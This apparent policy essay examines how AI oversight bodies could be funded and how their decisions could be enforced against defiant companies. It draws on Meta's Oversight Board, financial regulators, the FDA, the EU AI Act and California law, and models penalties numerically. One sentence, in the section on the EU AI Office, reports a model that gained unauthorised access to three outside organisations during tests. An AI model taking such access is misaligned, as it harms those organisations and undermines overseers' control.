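Meta's Oversight Board has an endowment that the company cannot take back, but it has still had to negotiate with Meta over its future. The board's outside experts review whether posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In October 2019 the company, then called Facebook, created a trust to fund the board. The trust reviews the board's annual budget and formally appoints and removes its members, according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019).

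| Year | Meta's commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | Initial costs |
| 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | $30 million, or at least $30 million a year | Through 2027 |
| 2026 | Undisclosed | Through 2028 |

Meta's second payment to its Oversight Board was $150 million, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). Accounts of the third differ. The board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) mentions a single contribution of $30 million, while Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026) cites a Reuters report of at least $30 million a year for three years. If the Reuters figure is right, Meta's minimum commitment fell from $50 million a year to $30 million. The board also made targeted budget cuts in 2024.

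In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. In May the board announced that Meta had promised more money to keep it running through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza thanked the company but gave no figure. Tolomia, citing Engadget, wrote that Meta had paid only half of a reduced sum for 2028.

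The Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) includes the full trust agreement, which shows how an irrevocable endowment could leave the board exposed. Meta gave up its claim to the money already in the trust, but nobody has to add more except under two clauses, one on trustees' liability and one on the corporate trustee's financial reports. The trustees also need Meta's consent to amend the agreement, form a new company or transfer money to another trust with a similar purpose. Without that consent, they must keep their spare cash in a specified government money market fund.

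These terms make it hard for the board to replace Meta's money. Platformer reported that one option under discussion in April was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. Under the agreement, the trustees could not form such a company without Meta's approval. According to Tolomia, the board has also sought to work with AI companies, but this would require changes to its legal documents, and Meta had not moved forward with those changes.

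The trust was a prepaid budget, since the board was spending the capital. A permanent endowment costs much more. If the board had kept the first $280 million intact and spent 4% of it each year, it would have had about $11 million to spend annually, well below even the $30 million that Reuters reported.

### What the board can decide

Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding rulings on individual posts. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that even these have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. The wording of the trust agreement supports this view, because Meta commits only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the board's decisions on content.

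Meta's Oversight Board can rule on very few of the appeals it receives. In 2024 it received 558,235 and issued 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Most of its influence must therefore come through its recommendations on Meta's general policies. Meta has to answer these publicly within 60 days but does not have to follow them.

Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), written for Meta, states that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. In its annual report, the board counted 74% of its recommendations as implemented, in progress or "work it already does". Including the last category makes the board look more influential than it is, since Meta would have done that work anyway. But some changes were substantial. Meta began labelling AI-generated images, video and audio in May 2024 after the board recommended it, and users viewed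 more than 690 million labelled posts on Facebook and Instagram over 29 days that October.

The Oversight Board's advisory role is weakest when Meta's leaders want to change direction. In early 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The board criticised the changes sharply in April but could not reverse them. Meta can also avoid advice by not asking for it. In 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on the war in Ukraine, and Platformer's sources said in 2026 that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

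The Oversight Board has continued to speak publicly despite financial pressure. In October 2026 it published a statement by its co-chairs on Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and on elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026). But outsiders cannot tell whether the prospect of losing Meta's money has affected which cases the board takes or how far its rulings go.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) argues that an AI oversight body needs irrevocable funding, published decisions, and members who can be removed only for cause. Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Oversight Board, which wants to extend its model, so they have an interest in AI companies copying it. Their advice is sound but incomplete. Such a body should also have a fixed schedule of future payments and the right to accept money and work from others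 without the company's consent.

### Levies and the companies that pay them

The 2002 law that governs audit committees also created a levy to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. Listed companies pay according to their market value, and brokers pay a share too. An auditor may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose payment is overdue, so companies have a strong reason to pay.

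Most of this money comes from the auditors' clients, which makes the board less dependent on the firms it inspects. But the board still depends on the government. The SEC approves its budget every year, and in 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC, though the Senate did not pass that provision.

A levy works less well when a regulator depends on a few large companies that can switch to another regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision regulated American savings banks and was funded by their fees. Washington Mutual, the largest of them, supplied 12–15% of its revenue. A 2011 US Senate report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that the agency's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years. The agency nevertheless rated the bank fundamentally sound until early 2008. Washington Mutual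 collapsed that September, in the largest bank failure in American history.

The director of the Office of Thrift Supervision had called one bank's chief executive his "largest constituent" in an email. But the fees that banks paid the agency may have done less harm than their freedom to choose their regulator. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, had switched to the agency in 2007, and the agency knew that banks could also leave. Its officials also believed in light regulation, so the fees don't fully explain its weak oversight. Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

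An AI levy would have the same concentration problem, because a handful of developers would pay nearly all of it. The law should set the rate and apply the levy to any developer that sells in the country, wherever it is based. The regulator would then have less reason to please developers, because it would not risk losing their payments.

### What drug companies got for their fees

American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, when slow reviews were keeping useful medicines from patients. In return, the agency accepted targets for how quickly it would decide on applications. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency negotiates the targets with the industry.

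Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to drugs. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn was about 56,000 years of life lost.

However, the deadlines seem to have made some approvals less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market, than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. The researchers revised their figures but kept their conclusion, and a larger study by Carpenter and others in 2012 supported it. Reviewers may have rushed to meet the deadline, although difficult drugs may also take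 longer to review.

The evidence is a stronger argument against letting companies negotiate how their overseer works than against charging them fees. An AI levy should not come with performance targets negotiated by the companies that pay it. Legislatures might also use a levy as an excuse to cut their own funding for the overseer. American drug law has a useful safeguard against this. The FDA may collect its fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a set level.

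### Public money

An overseer funded by public appropriation doesn't depend on the company's payments, but the company can still lobby legislators to cut its budget. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant buyers of American mortgages. The companies paid for it, but Congress had to approve the amount every year. In a 2006 report, the agency found that while it was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, the company's managers had used their contacts in Congress to try to cut the agency's budget until its director was replaced. When Congress created a new regulator in 2008, it let that agency collect and spend the companies' payments without annual approval.

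Congress had the same danger in mind when it designed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects borrowers and bank customers. Each quarter, the Federal Reserve must transfer to the bureau the amount "determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary" (statute quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After Court Order*). A legal cap limits the total. A payday lenders' trade group challenged this arrangement as unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in May 2024.

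The bureau's opponents then found other ways to cut off its money:

- In 2025 Congress lowered the cap. American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* put the new limit at $445 million, down from $785.4 million in 2024, a cut of 43%.
- The acting director, Russell Vought, refused to ask for funds. In November 2025 the Justice Department supported him with the theory that the Federal Reserve, which had been running at a loss, had no "combined earnings" to transfer.
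- The administration tried to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the bureau's staff.

The courts have mostly protected the bureau. On 30 December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson called the earnings theory an "unsupported and transparent attempt to starve" the bureau of funding (Fortune, 2025). Vought asked for $145 million the next month. A judge in California also ruled the refusal unlawful in March 2026 (Banking Dive), and a third judge agreed in September (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). In June an appeals court blocked the mass dismissals in a case the staff union had brought (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*).

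Still, the bureau's examinations of companies had stopped in February 2025, long before most of these decisions. A court can keep staff on the payroll but can't easily make a hostile director give them useful work. Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers* reported that in July 2026 Vought told a House panel that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and asked Congress to restrict its funding further.

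The statute let the director demand money without going through Congress's annual budget fights, but it had no safeguard against a director who wanted the bureau to have no money. An AI oversight body should receive its funding without anyone having to request it. The same rule would help a private body if a company managed to install a compliant chair.

### Pooled funds for testing AI

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something close to Gujarat's central pool. Each leading AI company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to change companies after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

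The proposal's central feature is sound because an assessor would no longer lose income by displeasing a particular company. But the proposal would begin with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and companies could presumably stop paying. It also relies on rotation, which Gujarat already required when 29% of its audits contained false passes. The fund should add random repeat tests, which were among the changes that together worked there.

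Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge because a developer that owns its data centres would pay a great deal, while one that rents the same computing power from a cloud company might pay little. A charge on total computing costs, including rent, would treat the two alike.

A more ambitious plan is for an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a body in July 2026, and days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar idea. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They would divide the work, with different rules for each part:

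| Work | Who should pay or do it |
|---|---|
| Defining what counts as "safe" and "tested" | Only money from outside the industry |
| Building shared testing tools | AI companies, through an engineering body |
| Evaluating the models | Institutions with a record of serving the public interest |

It makes sense to protect the definitions most, because a biased standard can make every evaluator pass a dangerous model, while a biased evaluator can misjudge only the model it is testing. Companies would also find it harder to misuse their funding of shared tools, since many evaluators would use them and could notice faults.

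Funding independent of AI companies may be hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues want no money generated by an AI company to influence the standards. A strict reading would rule out grants from the OpenAI Foundation and gifts from wealthy AI employees, who are among the most likely donors. Taxing AI companies should be acceptable if the money goes into general government revenue, because the companies would have no say in how the government spends it. Industry experts could still give evidence to the people writing the standards.

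The same proposal would have a company promise several years of funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This would also suit a company's own oversight body, whose testers need both funding and access to models.

### What a levy of 0.1% would buy

A 0.1% levy on a developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter would raise $17 million a quarter, or $68 million a year if revenue stayed the same. The oversight body might spend its annual budget as follows, based on assumed prices.

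| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 30 technical specialists at $1 million each, including overheads | $30 million |
| 10 lawyers, investigators and administrators at $400,000 each | $4 million |
| 4 investigations by outside firms at $3 million each | $12 million |
| Computing and model use for the body's own tests | $10 million |
| Secure offices and systems | $4 million |
| Reserve for lawsuits and emergencies | $8 million |
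| **Total** | **$68 million** |

The outside investigations are priced at about the cost of British financial regulators' skilled-person reviews. If one long test of an AI agent costs $100 in computing, $10 million a year would pay for 100,000 tests, or 5,000 on each of 20 model versions. The company should provide access to its models at cost, because it could otherwise shrink the testing programme by raising its prices.

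A staff of 40 could assign two specialists to each of the company's five riskiest research areas, run a team of 12 testers, and assign eight people to study incidents and read the company's reports, though it could not repeat everything that thousands of employees do. Pay is the most uncertain figure. If specialists with the right experience cost $2 million each, the same $30 million would pay for only 15 of them, and the body would have to rely more on outside firms.

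A levy on revenue can also raise too little from small developers and provide unstable funding from large ones. A start-up with $200 million in annual revenue would owe $200,000, which would not pay for one specialist, even if it were training a very dangerous model. Small developers could instead pay a minimum charge based on their computing power and share an oversight body. Large developers could pay the levy on their average revenue over the past two years, with a floor, so that a bad quarter does not force the body to dismiss its testers.

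At $8 million a year, the reserve would take more than eight years to reach a full year's budget. The company should therefore pay the first year's $68 million at the start, and the body should hold that money in case the company stops paying during a dispute.

The company could instead endow the body permanently. At a spending rate of 4% a year, a budget of $68 million would need an endowment of $1.7 billion, or 10% of one quarter's revenue. A company of this size could afford that, and the endowment would end arguments about renewal. The company should pay in cash, because an endowment of its own shares would give the body a financial interest in its growth. The budget would still fall behind if the company kept growing quickly, so a levy combined with a reserve is probably better.

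### Hiring people who can stay

Money does not guarantee that suitable people will apply. Nguyen and colleagues expect people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way to be the scarcest resource, since most of them now work at private companies. They recommend scholarships in return for service, stable careers, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop evaluators from using their positions to get jobs at AI companies.

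The body could borrow engineers from the company in the meantime, much as the OpenAI Foundation can under its support agreement. These engineers would know where the records are and how the tests work. But they would return to a manager who decides their promotions, so they should explain systems and build tools, and the body's own employees should write the findings.

Recruits from AI companies may have another conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often hold shares they cannot sell for some time. The body could hire such people at once but keep them away from work on their old employer until they have sold their shares. That is impossible if the body oversees only one company, but the company could agree to buy back the shares before the recruit starts, at a price set by an outside valuer.

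The oversight body must decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss, and the company should not be able to extend its own hiring freezes to the body when it cuts costs. Contracts of three or four years would also help. Specialists are more likely to leave well-paid jobs for posts that will outlast the next budget negotiation, and less likely to soften a report to keep their post.

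## Enforcing a decision the company resists

A company can launch a model even after an oversight body with money, staff and good information refuses its consent. Somebody else must then make the company obey. Few private parties have the right to sue, and the strongest public power over AI developers in late 2026 belongs to the European Union's AI Office, which can order a model off the European market. The Office's fines are a weaker threat to a company growing very fast, because the law ties them to the previous year's turnover. Limits on growth, or rules that put its executives' own shares at risk, would cost such a company much more.

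### Who can sue

Standing is the legal right to bring a matter to court. A board committee normally lacks standing to sue its own company because it is not a separate legal person. A foundation, or trustees acting for their trust, can sue if the company has broken a contract with them or the terms of their shares. OpenAI's safety committee would therefore need the Foundation's board to sue for it, and most of that board's members also sit on the company's board.

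Delaware lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, but only if those suing together own enough shares. The minimum is 2% of the shares at an unlisted company, and either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less, at a listed one. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May, so 2% would be worth about $17 billion, which only the Foundation and a few very large investors could reach. At Anthropic, which is listed, about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83 would be enough. If OpenAI lists its shares, the $2 million minimum will apply there too, making its directors much easier to sue.

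Directors will not become much easier to beat in court. Delaware treats their decision on how to balance profit against other interests as lawful if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. People a product might harm cannot sue under these rules unless they own shares.

A shareholder would have a better case if the company's charter required the overseer's written consent and managers had launched without it. The 2% rule wouldn't apply, because it covers only lawsuits about balancing, and a judge could check for a signature without second-guessing anyone's business judgment. This is another reason to put consent rights in the charter.

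The state attorney general usually enforces a charity's purpose. California also lets a charity's sitting directors and officers sue over a breach of its charitable trust, meaning the duty to use its assets for its stated purpose. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director who has already sued does not automatically lose standing when the charity fails to re-elect her. So an overseer on a California charity's board who expects to lose her seat should file any such suit before she leaves.

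### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and sued it in August 2024 over its turn towards profit. He asked the court to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI's board and to award damages to its charitable arm. OpenAI replied that a donor had no right to enforce the terms of a gift. It added that Musk had given up any such right by donating through intermediaries, mostly funds that legally own the money donors give them and pass it on at the donors' suggestion.

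Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in early 2026. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* sets out her reasoning. Until 1964, only California's attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust. The state's Supreme Court then extended that right to people with a "sufficient special interest", such as trustees, partly because one public office could not watch every charity. Later courts and legal authorities extended it to donors who had given money for a particular purpose. The judge thought that barring everyone who gave through an intermediary from suing would leave many charitable trusts with fewer people to enforce them.

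Musk still had to prove his claim that he gave on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open. The trial didn't settle this, because in May, after three weeks of evidence and two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The Decoder (2026) noted that the jury had answered only the questions about time limits, and that Musk planned to appeal.

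The ruling on standing comes from a single trial court, and the appeal could change it. For now it helps donors who attach clear conditions to their gifts and act quickly. It does little for employees, customers or members of the public.

Time limits on lawsuits are a more immediate problem for an overseer. In California, a victim of fraud has three years to sue from when they discovered the deception or should have discovered it. Musk testified that in 2017 he had begun to suspect he was "being swindled", and Altman sent him a draft term sheet for OpenAI's profit-making arm in 2018. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he learned the full extent only in 2023. An oversight body could also wait too long to sue if it spends years arguing politely in private while a company slowly stops asking for its consent.

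A contract can reduce that risk. Delaware lets the parties to a written contract involving at least $100,000 choose their own time limit, up to 20 years. The contract can also require the company to report any action it took without consent, so that it cannot later claim the body should have noticed.

### Getting a court order before the launch

A company can launch a model in an afternoon, years before a trial would end, so the body needs a temporary court order that keeps things as they are until a judge can hear the case. The court will usually ask whether the body is likely to win and whether waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair.

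In March 2025, a judge refused Musk's request for such an order against OpenAI's restructuring. According to Fortune (2025), she indicated she would be inclined to block the change if his donations had created a charitable trust, but it was unclear whether they had. A clearly worded consent right would remove most of that doubt.

The company can also agree in advance that launching without the body's consent would cause irreparable harm, accept the authority of a particular court, and promise not to launch while a judge considers an urgent request for an order blocking it. Delaware's judges often give weight to such promises. The promise not to launch needs a time limit, perhaps 14 days, or the body could delay a product for months with a hopeless case. If the judge grants the order, executives who ignore it risk being fined or jailed personally for contempt of court.

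### Public law in late 2026

A regulator can act without the oversight body's permission, and it has more lawyers than the body does. But none of the main AI laws directly requires a company to obey its own oversight body.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Enforcer | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | Corrective measures, withdrawal from the EU market, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
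| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

In the EU, the developers' duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only talk to them about compliance. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine the company, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also withdraw a model from the EU market, according to RANE (2026). A separate set of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change these powers.

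The Office used its new powers quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the riskiest models. By mid-October it had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the Office did this after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaigners and researchers urged it to use its full powers, including fining companies and removing models from the market.

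The Office may lack power over some dangerous decisions. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and both summer incidents happened during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports legal experts' doubts about how far the powers extend. If a company ignored its overseer's order to stop an internal experiment, it could argue that the Act did not apply. The argument would be weaker once the same model was on sale in Europe.

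Staffing also limits the Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) warns that a wealthy developer could also delay the strictest duties by contesting whether its model belongs in the riskiest class. This tactic is less useful to companies whose models clearly exceed the computing threshold.

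If a company ignores its oversight body, the body can at least ask the Office for help. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a complaint channel open to any person or organisation, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The body's rules should say that its members may use both.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they do not. If the framework states that no frontier model may go on sale without the oversight body's written approval, launching without approval breaks state law as well as a private promise. The body's right to approve changes to the safety policy should cover this clause too.

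New York's RAISE Act will also rely mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. The legislature passed it with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated those maximums down to $1 million and $3 million before she signed it in December 2025.

The US Congress has not given any federal agency a general power to approve or stop frontier models. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before release, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI, but a new bill would still need President Trump's signature. In December 2025, Trump ordered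 the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The industry-funded testing body that Hassabis proposed in July could become a stronger check. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Nguyen and colleagues explain that taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. Until then, a company that disliked the body's findings could leave.

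### When defiance pays

A company that thinks only about money will ignore a refusal if it expects to gain more than it loses. If *G* is the gain from defiance and *F* is the penalty, defiance stops paying when the chance of punishment reaches

*p = G / F*

Suppose a company has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month. Its overseer refuses to approve a model, but launching it a month early would raise that month's revenue by 10%, or about $0.57 billion.

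A $1 million fine would do little to deter the company here. Even if the company were certain to be fined, it would keep more than 99.8% of the gain. The attorney general would have to prove about 567 separate violations to cancel out that gain.

A fine of 3% of yearly turnover looks far more serious. At $17 billion a quarter, yearly turnover would be $68 billion and the maximum fine $2.04 billion. Defiance would no longer be profitable once the chance of that fine reached 28%. A regulator with a good record could persuade a company that the risk was that high.

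But the AI Act bases the limit on turnover in the preceding financial year. If the company had grown at the pace of the fastest AI developers, its turnover that year might have been only $5.6 billion. The maximum fine would then be $168 million, less than a third of the gain, and the company would profit from defiance even if it were certain to pay the fine. For the maximum fine to match the gain, the previous year's turnover would have to be about $19 billion.

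| Penalty | Cost to the company | Chance of punishment at which defiance stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| A repeated RAISE Act violation | $3 million | None is high enough |
| 30 days at $1 million a day, the minimum in the Senate bill | $30 million | None is high enough |
| 3% of the previous year's turnover of $5.6 billion | $168 million | None is high enough |
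| 3% of a turnover of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 28% |
| Three months without European sales, if Europe supplies a fifth of revenue | $3.4 billion | 17% |

This calculation counts all the extra revenue as profit. If computing and other costs took 60% of it, the gain would be $227 million. An 11% chance of a $2.04 billion fine would then be enough to deter the company, but a fine of $168 million would still be too small. Some customers would also have bought the model a month later. But regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, the company may not have to pay for years, and a company that launches first may keep its new customers for much longer than a month.

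Companies also care about their reputation and future dealings with the regulator, so a small fine can have some effect. But if lawmakers want the fine itself to deter, they should base it on current revenue or on what the company earned from the forbidden act. If the chance of punishment is one in five, the fine in this example would have to be five times the gain, or about $2.8 billion, to deter the company. Lawmakers can also authorize daily penalties that continue until the company obeys. The EU's separate law on online platforms allows them, and the law firm Sorainen reports that the shopping site AliExpress could face them in 2026 if it does not comply with a Commission decision.

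American courts refuse to enforce agreed damages that are out of proportion to the likely loss, so a private oversight body cannot rely on a huge fine written into its contract. It can instead borrow a remedy from investors. Holders of preferred shares often gain the right to elect extra directors if a company misses its dividends. A charter could likewise give the body's share class extra board seats as soon as a court or arbitrator finds that the company ignored a refusal.

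### Caps on growth

The American bank Wells Fargo has received both kinds of penalty. Its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. In September 2016, regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined it $185 million, less than 1% of its profit that year.

In an unusual step, the Federal Reserve in February 2018 forbade Wells Fargo to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank could keep serving customers, but to lend more in one area it had to shrink elsewhere. The cap would stay until the bank had improved its governance and risk controls and an outside reviewer had checked the work. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year.

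The Federal Reserve lifted its asset cap on Wells Fargo in June 2025, after more than seven years. While the cap was in place, JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to $4.4 trillion, though it bought a failed bank and might have outgrown Wells Fargo anyway. When the cap ended, Wells Fargo gave every full-time employee a $2,000 award, so staff as well as shareholders had a visible interest in satisfying the regulator.

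The cap worked like a consent right because it stayed in place by default, and the bank had to prove it had changed. It worked slowly. In 2021 another regulator fined Wells Fargo $250 million for failing to fix problems it had been told to fix in 2018. The Federal Reserve also relaxed the cap in April 2020 to let the bank make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Any regulator that caps an important company should expect similar pressure to relax the cap.

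In January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the plane at 38 a month until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The cap's separate effect is hard to measure, because Boeing's factory problems and a seven-week strike kept output well below 38 for much of 2024. But Boeing had a long list of orders and received most of the money for each plane on delivery, so its main way to recover was to build more planes, and the cap made that depend on its quality control.

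A growth cap hurts fast-growing companies most, and the AI Act's fines are weakest against those companies. Suppose the company earning $17 billion a quarter would otherwise grow by 20% each quarter, and a cap holds its revenue flat for two quarters. It would lose $3.4 billion in revenue in the first quarter and about $7.5 billion in the second, or $10.9 billion in total. A 5% chance of that loss would cancel almost all of the $0.57 billion gain from the early launch.

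A cap on an AI developer could forbid it to release a more capable model, or to use more computing power for training than it does now, until it has corrected the failure. Existing customers would keep their service, and security fixes would be exempt. The AI Office can already restrict the sale of a model in Europe, so it could impose part of this cap. No regulator would cap revenue directly, since the company could respond by raising prices or turning customers away.

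The company's charter could give a private body the same right. A company that ignored one refusal might ignore the cap too, but it would have to do so every day for months, with the help of engineers and computing suppliers who knew about the breach. The suppliers' contracts could require them to withhold extra capacity once a court confirmed the breach. Some suppliers own shares in the developers they serve, so the body should not rely on them to act without a court order.

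### Penalties for individuals

A company's shareholders pay its fines, while an executive who launches a product in defiance of the overseer may keep the bonus for it. Britain tried to correct this in banking after the 2008 financial crisis. Under its Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, regulators must approve senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

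The regulators have used these powers against a few prominent people. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He kept his job until 2021. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. TSB had already paid a fine of £48.65 million.

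Such a short list could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators rarely catch it. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator that, but the written statements do make clear who is responsible for what. An AI company should likewise make one named executive responsible for carrying out the oversight body's decisions, so that nobody can later claim that a launch happened without anyone deciding on it.

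Putting senior managers' pay at risk can add a larger threat. British banks must hold back part of senior managers' bonuses. After serious misconduct, they can cancel the unpaid part or reclaim money already paid. In October 2025, regulators shortened the longest required wait from eight years to four to make the banks more competitive. Four years may still be long enough for an AI company, because problems with a bad release would probably emerge sooner than problems with a bad mortgage.

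In the United States, listed companies must reclaim executives' bonuses that were based on accounts later found to be wrong, whoever was at fault. The rule does not cover safety, and boards differ in what they do voluntarily. Wells Fargo's board took back or cancelled about $69 million of pay from John Stumpf, its former chief executive, and a regulator later fined him $17.5 million and banned him from banking. Boeing's Dennis Muilenburg left in 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. He later paid $1 million to settle charges that he had misled investors about the plane's safety, without admitting or denying them.

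Fines on this scale would hardly trouble the people who run AI companies. Greg Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP. If an early launch raised the company's value by just 0.1%, an executive with a stake that size would gain $30 million, more than 30 times Staley's fine.

The stake itself can give an executive a reason to obey. Suppose such an executive agreed to place a tenth of it, worth $3 billion, with an independent custodian, and to forfeit those shares for knowingly overriding a refusal. A 1% chance of losing them would cancel the $30 million gain. Delaware's Supreme Court enforced a related agreement in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), in which former partners lost deferred payments for joining competitors. The company should ask for the promise when it hires executives or grants them new shares, since they have little reason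 to agree once a dispute has begun.

Forfeiture should apply only to deliberate defiance. If executives could lose billions for an honest mistake, the best candidates would refuse the job and those who took it would hide bad news from the overseer. An arbitrator whom neither side controls should decide what the executive knew. The forfeited shares should go to an unrelated charity, because an oversight body that received them would profit from finding the company's executives guilty.

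## Making the body act when acting is costly

Courts, fines and forfeited shares help only an overseer that decides to use them. Regulators with far more power than any AI committee have held back. Nuclear regulators drafted a shutdown order for a plant in Ohio but never issued it, and bank supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it collapsed. An oversight body's members are more likely to act if they have modest sanctions as well as drastic ones, and if some sanctions take effect unless they vote to stop them.

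### Why a drastic power makes a weak threat

Suppose a company is about to launch a model with a flaw that has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident. The expected harm is $100 million, and engineers could fix the flaw in 10 days. The oversight body's only power is to dismiss the chief executive. Its members think the resulting resignations and disruption would cost $2 billion, so dismissal makes sense to them only if the chance of an accident is above 20%. Managers can work this out too, so they launch the model without fixing the flaw.

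Suppose the body can also delay a launch by 30 days. Members estimate that a delay would cost $40 million, so ordering one is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.4%.

| Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Body that can only dismiss | Body that can also delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $20 million | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 1% | $100 million | Does nothing | Delays |
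| 10% | $1 billion | Does nothing | Delays |
| 25% | $2.5 billion | Dismisses | Delays first |

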